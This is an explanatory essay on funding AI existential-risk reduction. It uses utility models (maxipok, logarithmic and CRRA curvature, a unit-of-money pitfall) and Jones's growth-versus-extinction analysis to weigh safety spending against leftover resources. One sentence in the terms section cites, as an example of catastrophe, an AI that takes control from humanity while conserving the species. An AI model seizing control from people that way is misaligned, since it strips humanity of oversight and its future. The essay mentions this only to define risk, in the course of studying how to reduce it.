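# Valuing leftover resources against the chance of a good future when deciding what to spend on existential risk

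## The decision and the disagreement

A donor, foundation or government can spend money now to reduce existential risk from artificial intelligence, for example by funding research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Or it can invest the money to use later, if the world comes through the arrival of such systems intact. Safety spending makes that outcome more likely, and savings are useful only if it happens. So the right amount to spend depends partly on what money will be worth in a good future, and informed people disagree greatly about that.

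Suppose a foundation has starting wealth W of 100 million dollars and spends x of it on safety, and let p(x) be the probability of a good outcome when it spends x. Its leftover resources are whatever it still holds when the new technology arrives, which is W minus x if we ignore investment returns. Suppose also that spending 10 million dollars gives a 50% chance of a good outcome and spending 60 million gives 55%. (These figures are invented, and real foundations of this size change the odds far less.) The larger budget raises the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points but leaves the foundation with 50 million dollars less. To judge whether that is a good trade, the foundation needs a way to value both the leftovers and the good outcome.

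### The terms

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. If the chance of extinction is 6% and the chance of permanently losing most of that potential without extinction is another 4%, existential risk is 10%. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives as examples of the second kind of loss a global totalitarian regime that never falls and an AI that takes control from humanity but conserves the species much as people conserve giant pandas. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to define the term by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value, since the two definitions can cover different events.

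Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Raising annual economic growth from 3% to 30%, for example, would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to under three. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a change of similar scale in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, which discusses AI that could compress a century of technological progress. Some authors refer instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work. A good outcome is a future after TAI in which no existential catastrophe has occurred. Futures that meet this low bar may still differ a great deal.

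A utility function u assigns a value to each amount of resources, which lets us compare gambles. If u assigns 10 to one million dollars, 16 to four million and 0 to nothing, then an even chance of four million or nothing has an expected utility of 8, so a sure million is better.

Logarithmic utility rises by the same amount each time resources double, with no upper limit. Going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much utility as going from $100 million to $200 million. Going from a million to a billion adds as much as going from a billion to a trillion, because each takes about ten doublings.

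The logarithm belongs to a family of functions that economists call CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion. A single number, the curvature γ (θ in some papers), sets how fast extra resources lose value. If a donor becomes twice as rich, the next dollar is worth as much to them as before when γ is 0, half as much when γ is 1 (the logarithmic case), and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

When curvature is above 1, utility is bounded, meaning it never exceeds a fixed ceiling however large the resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates a ceiling with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that flattens out, and applies it to the total wellbeing in the world rather than to anyone's money. On that curve, one unit of wellbeing gives 76% of the maximum utility, two units give 96%, and three give 99.5%, so even enormous further gains can add only about 0.5%.

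Maxipok is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A foundation that follows it spends the 60 million, because doing so raises that probability from 50% to 55%. It would spend everything it had for the same increase.

A foundation that cares only about the logarithm of its leftovers may make the opposite choice. If money is counted in millions and a catastrophe scores zero, spending 10 million yields 0.50 × ln 90, or 2.25, and spending 60 million yields 0.55 × ln 40, or 2.03, so the smaller budget wins. Counting in thousands of dollars reverses the ranking, with 5.70 for the smaller budget and 5.83 for the larger, because the change of unit adds a constant to the score of every surviving world but not to the score of a catastrophe. That constant acts as a fixed value of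 a good outcome, A, which is the part of a good future's value that does not depend on the decision-maker's leftovers. With money counted in millions, an A of about 4.4, roughly the score of 90 million in leftovers, is enough to make the larger budget better.

### Dickens and Kiely, August 2021

The clearest statement of the dispute is in a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited money and time. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Dickens (2021) asked whether donors should spend faster on AI safety if they expect AGI sooner. His model produced a spending schedule, the share of a budget to spend each year or decade. In the model, everyone dies unless donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives. If humanity survives, the donors receive utility equal to the logarithm of their remaining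 capital. Earlier arrival dates led to faster spending, though never above 5% of capital a year.

William Kiely, a reader, objected to the logarithm two days later. If a friendly AGI can deal with every later existential risk, he argued, an altruist gains the whole "cosmic endowment", meaning everything humanity could one day make of the resources it can reach in space. Leftover capital might let people begin settling space slightly sooner, which he thought trivial compared with the probability of getting a friendly AGI. He concluded that the model should follow maxipok and ignore leftovers. A donor who values leftovers logarithmically, he added, will accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe in return for enough extra capital afterwards, and so will spend less on safety than Kiely thought right.

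Dickens replied within the hour that he had no well-formed view of the world after AGI and did not think it obvious that the logarithm was more appropriate than simply maximising the chance of a good outcome. An earlier draft of his model had done what Kiely wanted, giving leftovers no value and minimising the probability of extinction. That version led to spending a much larger share of the budget each decade and, under some conditions, everything that remained at once.

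He had dropped it because it seemed to him to make the question trivial. If money can buy only safety research, donors should buy a lot of it. When he gave money a competing use after AGI, nearer AGI dates still meant faster spending. He considered this a stronger result because it held up under a harder test, even if the new model was no more accurate.

Kiely was not persuaded. It seemed odd to him that a single stock of altruistic capital should fund one cause before AGI and any cause after it. He suggested dividing the capital into two stocks, one for AI safety and one for other causes, each with its own spending rate. Dickens answered that he had left out the other causes to keep the model solvable, because he only wanted to know whether timelines matter.

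His defence holds up for that purpose, because two quite different objectives gave the same direction, and a reader who wants only the direction need not choose between them. But they gave different amounts, and a donor needs to know how much to give. Kiely's two stocks do not remove this difficulty, because somebody still has to decide how much goes into the safety stock, which again means weighing safety against everything else the money could do. His argument also depends on its opening condition, that a friendly AGI ends existential risk. If it does not, leftover capital can help to reduce the remaining risks, and it is no longer trivial even by maxipok's standard. Dickens's post had left open both that possibility and the opposite one, that AGI might change the economy so radically that altruistic capital becomes nearly useless.

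### Three questions

Some donors think leftover resources will be worth almost nothing. ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who has pledged part of his income to charity, reasons in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* that if superintelligence goes badly, he will not be alive to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will much need his help. He concludes that he should give soon, and to global health. Worthless leftovers are a reason to spend early, but showing that the money should go to AI safety takes a further argument.

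Dickens has since moved towards the same view of leftovers. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), he models his own giving and assumes that his money will not matter after the "singularity", his word for the point at which AI remakes the world. He spreads his donations over the time he expects to have rather than adopting maxipok. With a median estimate of seven years, that means giving away about a fifth of the fund at first.

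Others think money held back could be worth far more than money today. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss investment returns of 10 to 100 times, and a period in which AI systems can do the work that charities now struggle to hire people for. They would spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up technological progress. The outcome may still be undecided then, so part of their case is about spending on the transition at the right time and has little to do with enjoying a good future once it is safe.

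Kiely thought that leftover resources do not matter beside the chance of a good outcome. His view is strongest if all good futures are about equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes that premise, arguing that if good futures range from mediocre to superb, money that helps bring about the better ones may do as much good as money that prevents catastrophe. Most of MacAskill's critics start from other premises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, holds that philanthropists who expect an intelligence explosion should spend as fast as they can to make it go well, since afterwards either the cause will be lost or funding will be abundant.

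Proposals for how much to spend vary widely. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill has a large donor giving away about 5% of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She would put the figure at 30 to 50%. Much of her case rests on practical matters, such as the years it takes to build an organisation and the large amount of new money she expects from people who hold shares in AI companies, so disagreement about the value of leftover resources doesn't explain the whole gap. In the comments, though, she traces part of the difference between MacAskill and Mowshowitz to how widely MacAskill thinks good futures vary.

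### A donor, a pool of donors, a society

The same equation gives different answers to different people, because W, p(x) and the meaning of "leftover" all change with the person who decides.

A single donor takes everyone else's spending as given. Her own spending barely changes p(x), and her savings barely change what the world will have afterwards. Utility is therefore almost linear in the amount she saves, even if it curves sharply over the range of what the group could save. Suppose like-minded people will hold a billion dollars after TAI and its value to them is logarithmic. One donor's extra million raises total utility by about 0.0010, and her second million adds the same amount to within a tenth of a per cent.

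Carol N gives much more weight to what other people do. She imagines a donor whose billion dollars makes up half of this year's philanthropic funding. If he waits until his investments have grown tenfold, other people's AI shares will have grown too, and his ten billion may be 1% of a trillion dollars in yearly funding. *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens, 2020) likewise found that spending by outsiders strengthens the case for giving now. Even Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

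A pool of like-minded donors cannot treat its own total as given. Its spending can shift p(x) noticeably, and it faces the full effect of diminishing returns on both research and leftovers. The 2021 model represents all donors to AI safety as one such pool with one schedule. Real pools do not set a rate so neatly. Alex HT, a commenter on that model, thought that Open Philanthropy, then a dominant funder in the field, based its spending on how many good projects it could find, and that the individual's task was to bring it slightly better ones.

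Using a single W also understates the uncertainty about the pool's wealth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major funders have much of their money invested in AI, and asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Such a crash would shrink the savings of most of the pool at once.

For a whole society, the leftovers are what people live on, including their consumption, health care and the services they use, rather than a charitable fund. Governments already weigh small risks of death against such things through the value of a statistical life, the amount that people or governments pay per death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay 100 dollars to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is 10 million dollars. A society can also set a limit on what it will give up, without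 using a utility function. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who minimizes the risk of catastrophe while keeping customers' loss of AI services under a fixed cap.

How much a society should spend also depends on whose interests it counts. The case for maxipok rests on the immense number of people who might live in the far future, but a government answers to people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people, who will otherwise die of age and disease, and finds that it is often worth accepting even a high probability of catastrophe for their sake. The paper is about when to build superintelligence, so it sets no safety budget, and it does not withdraw maxipok, which concerns the impartial good. But a treasury that reasoned from its premises would give up far more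 safety for present benefits than a donor who follows maxipok could.

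## Writing down what is to be maximised

One formula can hold both Dickens's position and Kiely's. The foundation chooses x, its spending on safety, to maximise

V(x) = p(x) × [A + u(W − x)]

The expression in brackets is the value of a good outcome, which is a fixed part, A, plus the utility of whatever the foundation still holds. The probability of a good outcome, p(x), multiplies the whole expression because a catastrophe is worth zero.

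A foundation can score catastrophe at zero without changing its best level of spending, provided it scores a good outcome by how much better it is than catastrophe. If catastrophe had some other value C, the expected value would be p times the value of a good outcome plus (1 − p) times C. That equals C plus p times the gap between the two values. C is the same whatever the foundation spends, so only the second term affects the choice. For example, a foundation that scores a good outcome at 100 and a catastrophe at −50, perhaps because it fears permanent tyranny more than extinction, can use 150 and zero instead. The formula does leave out any use that leftover money might have after a catastrophe that people survive.

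Treating A as a constant is a stronger assumption, because A covers everything that happens after TAI, including later dangers. Dickens assumed only one possible extinction event. He had earlier worked on models with a recurring threat of extinction, similar to some by Tom Sittler, but could not find the best spending plan for any of them. If dangers remain after TAI and leftover money can reduce them, that use of the money belongs in u.

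### The best amount to spend

One more dollar for safety has two effects. It raises the probability of a good outcome by p′ (the slope of p), and each unit of probability is worth A + u. It also leaves the foundation a dollar poorer, which costs u′ (the slope of u) in the worlds that turn out well, and those have probability p. At the best x the two effects balance, so p′ × (A + u) = p × u′. Dividing both sides by p × (A + u) gives

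p′/p = u′/(A + u)

The left side is the proportional gain in the probability of a good outcome from spending one more dollar on safety, and the right side is the proportional loss in the value of that outcome. The foundation should stop spending when the two are equal. If the loss is larger than the gain from the first dollar, the foundation should spend nothing.

Take the foundation with 100 million dollars again, and count money in millions, so that W = 100. Suppose that

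p(x) = 0.8 + 0.1 × (1 − e^(−x/25))

Without any spending, the chance of a good outcome is 80%. The first 25 million raises it to 86.3%, the next 25 million to 88.6%, and the full 100 million to 89.8%. No amount of spending can raise it above 90%. These figures are again invented.

Suppose utility is logarithmic and A is zero. The first million raises the chance of a good outcome by about 0.4 percentage points, which is 0.5% of the original 80%. It lowers the logarithm of the leftovers from 4.605 to 4.595, or about 0.2%, so it is worth spending. Each further million raises the chance by less and takes a larger proportion of the value of what remains. The proportional gain and loss are equal, at 0.26%, when the foundation has spent 14.7 million.

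The condition compares proportions, so the starting odds matter as well as the improvement. Suppose the same spending adds the same number of percentage points, but the chance of a good outcome starts at 10% instead of 80%. The foundation then spends about 41.5 million, because it would rarely have been able to use the leftovers it gives up, and a four-point gain is proportionally much larger from 10% than from 80%.

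### From leftovers to maxipok

If A is zero and u is a logarithm, the objective is p(x) × ln(W − x), which has the form of Dickens's 2021 model. His donors decide every ten years for two centuries, so his model sums one such product per decade. Each product is the chance that AGI arrives in that decade, times the chance that donors have by then paid for enough research, times the logarithm of their remaining capital.

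Raising A moves the answer towards Kiely's. Dividing the objective by A doesn't change which x is best, and it turns the bracket into 1 + u/A. As A grows, u/A approaches zero, leaving only p(x) to maximise, which is maxipok.

| Utility of leftovers | A | Best x (millions) | Left over (millions) | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80.0% |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 14.7 | 85.3 | 84.4% |
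| Logarithmic | 100 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 89.3% |
| Logarithmic | 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 0.01 | 89.8% |

An A of 100 is easier to judge in doublings. Each doubling of leftovers adds 0.69 to the logarithm, so 100 is worth about 144 doublings of the foundation's money. Raising A from zero to 100 adds 53 million to the safety budget and almost five percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. Raising it from 100 to a million moves nearly all the remaining money into safety but adds only half a point. In this example, then, people who disagree about whether A is 100 or a million would spend a third of the budget differently, with little effect on the chance of a good outcome.

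With logarithmic utility, the foundation keeps about 12,000 dollars even when A is a million. The logarithm falls without limit as leftovers approach zero, so no finite A can justify spending the last dollar. With linear utility, the foundation spends nothing until A passes 100, the value it would put on keeping its entire fund, and spends everything once A reaches about 12,260.

Some models of safety spending start from a maxipok objective. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a philanthropist who maximises the probability that humanity builds safe AI. The model allows for a "fire alarm" that reveals when AGI will arrive, after which the philanthropist aims to spend all the remaining money before that date, because any money left then has no value.

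Maxipok doesn't imply spending everything today. If the foundation can spend at many different dates, money it holds back can earn a return and buy more safety research later. Dickens found this in the version of his model that gave leftovers no value. If investments paid little and AGI was near, donors spent a little each decade and then spent everything they had left, usually in or just before the decade of greatest risk. If returns were high or AGI was far off, they always kept something for later. In the one-decision formula used here, x is the total the foundation will spend on safety before TAI, whenever it spends it.

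### The unit of money

The example with A at zero has a fault, which is that the best safety budget depends on the unit used for money. If an analyst at the foundation enters the budget in dollars, as 100,000,000, instead of in millions, as 100, the best safety budget rises from 14.7 million dollars to 39.8 million, even though the foundation has the same money and the same chances and A is still zero.

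The same effect reversed the ranking of the 10 million and 60 million budgets earlier. Switching from millions to dollars adds the logarithm of a million, about 13.8, to the score of every surviving world and nothing to the score of a catastrophe. The foundation would get the same result by counting in millions and setting A to 13.8.

| Unit of money | Added to every surviving world | Best x (millions of dollars) | Leftovers at which survival scores the same as catastrophe |
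|---|---|---|---|
| Billions of dollars | −6.9 | 0 | $1 billion |
| Millions of dollars | 0 | 14.7 | $1 million |
| Thousands of dollars | 6.9 | 31.4 | $1,000 |
| Dollars | 13.8 | 39.8 | $1 |
| Cents | 18.4 | 43.7 | 1 cent |

The last column shows how the analyst's choice of unit unintentionally determines when survival scores better than catastrophe. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a surviving world in which the foundation has one unit of money left scores the same as a catastrophe, and one in which it has less scores worse. If the unit is a million dollars, a flourishing world in which the foundation has half a million dollars left scores below human extinction. If the unit is a dollar, this happens only when the foundation has less than a dollar left.

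If the fund is counted in billions, it is 0.1 and its logarithm is −2.3. Survival then scores below zero however much of the fund is left, so the foundation spends nothing on safety and would even welcome a higher chance of catastrophe. Setting starting wealth to 1 to simplify the model gives the same result, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and the logarithm of anything smaller is negative. Somebody will probably notice the fault in these cases, but analysts who count in thousands or in dollars get answers that look reasonable, so they have no particular reason to check them.

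Economists have long used logarithmic utility in saving problems without this trouble. Suppose a household has 100,000 dollars to divide between two years and adds up the logarithm of what it spends in each. If spending is measured in thousands of dollars, an even split scores 7.82 and a 60–40 split scores 7.78. If it is measured in dollars, they score 21.64 and 21.60. Changing the unit adds 13.8 to both scores, so the even split still scores higher by the same margin.

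Changing units is also harmless when the household faces a risk of death it can't alter. If a retired woman has a 90% chance of living into the second year, she weights that year's logarithm by 0.9, and changing from thousands to dollars adds 13.1 to every plan she could choose. The change becomes a problem when she can pay for better odds of survival, for example by buying a safer car. The constant from the second year is then multiplied by a probability that depends on her choice, so the change adds more to plans with better odds. Spending on existential risk always has this feature, because its purpose is to change p.

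This is consistent with the usual rule that adding a constant to a utility function leaves decisions unchanged, because the rule requires adding the constant to every outcome, including the bad one. If the analyst who switched to dollars had also raised the score of catastrophe from zero to 13.8, the best budget would have stayed at 14.7 million.

Linear utility avoids the problem when A is zero, because changing the unit multiplies every score by the same number and the score for a catastrophe stays at zero. When A is not zero, the analyst has to convert it along with the money. The problem is worse when curvature is above 1, but it is also harder to overlook. At a curvature of 2, the standard function is −1 divided by the amount of money, which is negative at every level of wealth and in every unit. If A is zero, survival then always scores worse than extinction, and anyone who runs the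 numbers will see that something is missing. The error is easier to miss with the logarithm, which gives sensible-looking answers in most of the units that people use.

### Whether Dickens's model has the problem

Dickens's objective, as he words it, does have this property, because extinction scores zero and his post does not name the unit in which he counts capital. In a comment, he quotes the line of his published Python program that updates capital each decade. That line multiplies capital by the share left unspent and by ten years of investment returns, so it works the same way in any unit. The chance of having done enough research also stays the same if starting capital and the cost of the research are both converted to the new unit. Only the logarithm taken at the end depends on the unit.

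The effect could be large. Suppose the donors hold ten billion dollars. If the program measures capital in billions of dollars, theirs scores 2.3, and losing half of it reduces the value of surviving by 30%. If it measures capital in dollars, theirs scores 23, and the same loss reduces that value by only 3%. Donors in the second case would give up far more capital for the same improvement in their chances of survival. Anyone with the program can test for this by multiplying every monetary input by a million and running it again. If the code applies the rule as Dickens states it, without a correcting constant, the recommended spending rates will change.

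His main conclusion, that spending should be faster if AGI will arrive sooner, is fairly safe, because it held in both versions of his model and changing the unit only moves the model between them. But the specific spending rates, such as a peak of 3% a year for AGI around 2050 and 5% for AGI within a decade, depend on one unstated choice about how much survival is worth.

Units can also cause errors in a model that ignores leftovers. A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's model pointed out that the relative value it gave to spending before and after the fire alarm seemed to depend on the unit of money. The likely source is a power function, in which a lower exponent should mean that returns to spending diminish faster. But raising a number to the power of one half reduces it only if the number is above 1, so 100 becomes 10 but 0.1 becomes 0.32. Lowering the exponent therefore weakens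 the effect of a fund counted as 100 million and strengthens that of the same fund counted as 0.1 billion. One of the modellers replied that the main results were unaffected, because they assumed no spending after the alarm and counted in millions, with starting capital of about a thousand. He planned to use the same exponent before and after the alarm and represent the difference with a multiplier, which removes the problem.

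### Setting the zero point

To repair the logarithmic objective, the foundation has to state in real money what it is comparing. One way is to define u as the logarithm of the ratio of leftovers to a reference amount, say one million dollars, and A as the value of a good outcome in which the foundation has that amount left. If an analyst then switches from millions of dollars to dollars, the reference amount changes from 1 to 1,000,000, so the ratio and the answer stay the same.

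Another option is to define u as the logarithm of one plus the same ratio, which avoids the logarithm's steep fall near zero. A foundation with no money left then has a utility of zero, and A is the value of a good outcome in which it has nothing. With A = 0 and a reference amount of one million dollars, the best budget is 14.9 million, almost the same as before. With a reference amount of one dollar, it is about 40 million. The reference amount still matters, but it is now an explicit assumption that a colleague can question. Setting A = 0 also now clearly means valuing a thriving world in which the foundation has no money the same as extinction, which is a strange view for an altruist to hold.

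The foundation can choose A by asking what is the largest chance of existential catastrophe it would accept to double its leftover money from 100 million dollars to 200 million, if a good outcome were otherwise certain. With logarithmic utility, the answer is 0.69 divided by the sum of A and the logarithm of the doubled fund. The original example counted in millions and set A to zero, which implies that the foundation would accept a 13% chance. Counting in dollars, with A still at zero, implies 3.6%. If the fund is counted in millions, an A of 100 implies about 0.7%, and an A of a million implies about one in 1.4 million.

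Few philanthropists, if any, would accept a 13% chance of human extinction to turn 100 million dollars into 200 million, so the first version should not be used as a statement of anyone's values, though it is convenient as a simplified model. The largest risk a foundation would accept for the same doubling can also be used to set its A. If that risk is one in a thousand, A is about 688, and in this example the foundation should spend about 89 million dollars. For a society, whose leftover resources are people's living standards, the value of a statistical life can be used to set the zero point from choices people already make.

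## Choosing how fast extra resources lose value

Setting the zero point fixes what survival is worth at today's level of wealth. TAI may multiply that wealth, so the foundation also has to decide how much the extra money would improve a good outcome. In the CRRA family this depends on one number, the curvature γ:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption or, for a foundation, leftover money. At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm instead. Adding a constant moves the zero point without changing the shape of the curve.

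| γ | u(c) before any constant | Value of the next dollar after wealth doubles | Largest loss worth risking on a coin toss to double one's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | unchanged | 100% |
| 1 | ln c | one half | 50% |
| 2 | −1/c | one quarter | 33% |
| 3 | −1/(2c²) | one eighth | 24% |

The last column describes a coin toss in which someone either doubles their wealth or loses the share shown. A person with linear utility would stake everything they own, and a person with a γ of 3 would stake less than a quarter of it.

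When γ is 2, doubling resources from 100 million dollars to 200 million raises utility from −0.01 to −0.005. Utility can never rise above zero, so this doubling provides half the utility that any increase above 100 million could add. When γ is 3, it provides three quarters.

### What a boom does to savings

Suppose TAI multiplies saved money by G, so the foundation's leftovers become G × (W − x). Each saved dollar becomes G dollars, but each of those is worth G^(−γ) times as much as before because the foundation is G times richer. TAI therefore multiplies the marginal value of a saved dollar by G^(1−γ). If money grows tenfold, a saved dollar is worth ten times as much when γ is 0, the same when γ is 1, a tenth as much when γ is 2, and a hundredth as much when γ is 3.

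To compare curvatures fairly in the earlier example, with 100 million dollars to divide, the utility functions must agree on how much survival is worth before the boom. One measure of this is u(W) / (W × u′(W)), which divides the utility of surviving with the whole fund by the utility the fund would have if every dollar added as much as the last. This ratio is 4.6 in the logarithmic example. Adding a suitable constant to each of the other functions gives them the same ratio, and the best safety budgets are then as follows.

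| γ | Best x without a boom (millions) | Best x when savings grow tenfold (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 22.1 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 47.6 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 62.4 |

Without a boom, greater curvature slightly lowers the safety budget, because spending makes the foundation poorer and each remaining dollar more precious. A tenfold boom reverses the order. The foundation with a γ of 2 nearly quadruples its safety budget, since it will be rich after TAI whatever it does now, while the one with linear utility stops spending on safety altogether. (With no constant added, as in the earlier example, linear utility gives a budget of zero both with and without the boom.)

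The logarithmic budget also rises, from 14.7 million to 22.1 million. The boom leaves the marginal value of a saved dollar unchanged, but a tenfold gain adds 2.3 to the score of every surviving world, which makes survival more valuable. If savings grow a hundredfold, the top of the range that MacAskill and Davidson discuss, the best budget is about 27 million under the logarithm and 73 million when γ is 2. So a donor can't use an expected boom as an argument for saving without also giving a view about γ.

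### Estimates of γ

Most estimates of γ come from the way people save, insure themselves or pay tax. In *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from the relation between consumption and investment returns. The average was 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish large, statistically significant estimates lowered the average to about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

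They warn against reading a mean of 1 as support for logarithmic utility. In a CRRA function, γ measures dislike of risk but also sets how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. An earlier survey of evidence on the timing of spending implies a γ of about 3, so no single CRRA function fits both findings.

Other methods give figures in between. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, used four of them, including ones based on income tax schedules and insurance purchases, and estimated 1.5. Their margin of error excludes 1, the value official British guidance used at the time. Hammitt (2026) cautions that every available method needs strong assumptions, which researchers do not always recognise, and concludes that analysts have to use judgement to choose a value.

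A more serious difficulty is that TAI could raise people's incomes far beyond the levels that researchers have studied. The policy scholar Daniel Acland says in a piece for Equitable Growth (2025) that researchers know little about the marginal utility of income outside a range of roughly $14,000 to $140,000. Growth scenarios for TAI include a 55-fold rise in living standards, which would raise an American's annual consumption from $40,000 to $2.2 million. Whether utility has a ceiling depends on what happens at still larger amounts. A utility curve could have a γ of 1 throughout Acland's range and flatten above it, or do the reverse, and we couldn't tell which from present data.

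These numbers also may not apply to extinction at all. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that in CRRA models, the number that describes how an individual spreads consumption over time also determines humanity's willingness to risk its own existence. They see no obvious reason why the two should match, and recommend caution about results that assume they do, including their own. A person who saves little for old age may still be horrified by a 1% chance that humanity ends.

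None of these estimates comes from a foundation either. A household's γ describes how quickly it runs out of things it wants, while a foundation's depends on how quickly it runs out of good projects. If a foundation pays for vaccinations in one district after another at the same cost and benefit, its γ is close to zero until it runs out of districts, however risk-averse the people in them are.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

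The most influential use of γ for this problem is in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, published in a journal the following year. Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. Like the foundation, his society weighs a probability of survival against the value of resources afterwards, though it gains safety by giving up growth rather than by spending money.

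In his first model, a society can run a powerful AI for T years. Consumption grows at a rate g during that time, and each year carries a risk δ of extinction. Growth then stops, and the survivors keep the same level of consumption for ever. To simplify, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today. The first factor is the chance of survival.

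Jones sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant, ū, to the CRRA formula so that being alive has positive utility. He bases ū on the value of a statistical life, which in the United States is around 10 million dollars for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or 250,000 dollars per year of life. Average consumption is about 40,000 dollars a year, so he takes a year of life to be worth six years' consumption. The foundation's example set this ratio at 4.6. With today's consumption counted as 1, ū is 6 for logarithmic utility and 7 when γ is 2. When γ is 2, ū is also the upper limit on utility.

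One more year of AI lowers the chance of survival by a proportion δ. It raises the utility of survivors by a proportion g/v, where v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption. Society should stop when these proportions are equal, which happens when v has risen to g/δ.

Suppose growth is 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, figures that Jones chose for illustration. Society should then run the AI until v, the value of a year of life, rises from six years' consumption to ten. With logarithmic utility, v rises by 1 each time the logarithm of consumption rises by 1, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v rises linearly with consumption, and a gain of 57% is enough. Society stops after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. When γ is 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% risk.

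If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. Under the logarithm, doubling the risk therefore changes the advice from 40 years of AI to none. That is a good reason not to trust the advice where experts disagree about the risk by much more than a factor of two.

The stopping rule also gives different results for rich and poor people. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times theirs. At a 2% annual risk, the poorer person would want to run the AI for a while and the richer one would not.

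### Cutoffs, singularities and longer lives

In Jones's second model, society chooses once between going on as it is, with consumption growing by 2% a year, and adopting AI, which brings faster growth after a one-time risk of killing everyone. His cutoff is the largest risk worth taking. He discounts the future by 2% a year, with 1% for mortality and 1% for a combination of impatience and the birth rate.

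When γ is 2, utility in any year is 7 minus 1/c, where c is consumption. If everyone lived at the ceiling of 7 forever, total utility at a 2% discount rate would be 7/0.02, or 350. Because consumption is finite, the actual total is lower by 1 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the growth rate. That reduction is 25 with 2% growth and 8.3 with 10% growth, giving totals of 325 and 341.7. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of survival times 341.7 exceeds 325, so the cutoff is a 4.9% chance of not surviving.

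| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption represents an economic singularity, in which output grows without limit almost at once. When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises the total only to 350, so even unlimited wealth is not worth an extinction risk above 7.1%. If γ is 1 or less, unlimited wealth has unlimited value, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and considers it a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

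Longer lives change the result far more than extra growth does. If AI halves annual mortality from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200 and the discount rate falls to 1.5%. With a γ of 2 and growth of 10%, the total becomes 458 and the cutoff rises to 29%. A ceiling on the utility of consumption does not limit this gain, because extra years of life count in full.

Giving more weight to the future lowers the cutoff if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but raises it if AI lengthens lives. Jones lowers the non-mortality part of the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%. This part can be negative because the birth rate is subtracted from it. If AI brings a singularity but leaves mortality unchanged, the cutoff for a γ of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would now destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91%, because the discount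 rate is then 0.55% without AI and only 0.05% with it, which makes the future with AI worth about 11 times as much.

Much of that gain comes from additional people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. As a check, he considers a world with a constant number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling lifespans in that world doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. Someone who cares about average wellbeing, or who doubts that more people make the world better, has no reason to accept the 91% figure.

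A high cutoff is consistent with high spending on safety. The cutoff compares a world with AI to a world without it, but a foundation that cannot stop AI has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. For that decision, the prospect of 200-year lives raises the value of a good outcome from 341.7 to 458, which makes each percentage point of survival worth a third more. Someone who would accept a 29% risk to get AI should therefore be willing to pay more to reduce that risk. Jones left safety spending out of this model and took it up in a later paper.

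### Why Growiec and Prettner find much lower cutoffs

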